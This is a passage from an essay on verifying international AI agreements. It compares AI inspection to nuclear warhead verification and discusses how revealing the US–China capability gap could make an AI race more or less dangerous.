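Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem, how to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning its design. Engineers have built devices that take a secret measurement and display only a yes or a no. An AI version could examine a workload inside a sealed computer and report whether it broke the rules. But the host would have to trust that the machine wasn't secretly sending out data, and the inspectors would have to trust that the host hadn't tampered with it.

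Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) find in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that learning about a rival can also change how the two sides behave in the race itself, making it safer or more dangerous. Both effects appear in the two-team example from Armstrong and colleagues. At full enmity, knowing both teams' capabilities lowers the risk if the stronger team's lead is greater than 0.5 and raises it if the lead is smaller. With capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the lead is smaller than 0.5 in three cases out of four.

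The United States and China look more like those three cases, since most measurements put them months apart. If inspectors confirmed that gap while both countries were still racing, they might frighten the leader into cutting safety and encourage the trailing side to sprint. The same news would do less harm after both had stopped, because each would then first want to know whether the other was still building. But the two governments can't halt first and inspect afterwards, because to agree on what to stop, they would have to declare their existing chips, data centres and models while still racing.
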